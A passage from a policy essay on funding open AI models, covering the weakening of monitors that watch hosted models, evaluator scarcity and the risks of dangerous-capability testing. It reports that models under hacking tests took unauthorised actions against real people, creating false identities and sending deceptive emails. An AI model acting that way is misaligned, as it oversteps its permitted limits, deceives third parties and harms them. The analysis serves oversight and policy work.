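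Hosted access is also less secure than it looks because it depends on monitors, often other AI models, to watch what the hosted model does and stop it before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A public host would need to limit what the model can access as well as monitor it.

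Test results also go out of date. Wallace and colleagues improved their model's biology scores partly by giving it a web browser, and other people will invent better tools after a model is released. If the limit is 60 and the agency expects new tools to add eight points over the next year, it should publish only models that score below 52, though nobody can forecast such gains well. Many of these tools would also improve other open models, so they would change a model's absolute danger more than its danger relative to those models.

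Skilled evaluators are scarce. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security, studied just over 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. Testing the ten large projects and five small ones selected from the hypothetical portfolio of 100 grants would require about as many evaluations as AISI has managed in a year, and AISI has other work to do.

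Testing can itself be dangerous. During hacking tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reports. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The AI Security Institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

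If the agency relied on a single evaluator, a similar pause would leave every developer in a grant programme waiting. The worst-case test adds another risk, because the evaluator deliberately creates a more dangerous version of the model it received. OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss. An evaluator working for the government should keep such models on isolated machines and delete them when it no longer needs them for an appeal.

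Even a perfect test would not cover developers who take no public compute. A law could cover more of them, but AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that licensing would hold back open models in particular, and that some proposals in Congress would make it a crime even to download an open model. A grant condition is much less restrictive, since a developer who dislikes it can look for other funding.

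Evaluators can still learn something by testing models whose release they can't stop, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. A funder could pay for more such tests. They would give defenders some warning and provide the best open model's score, which every grant decision needs.
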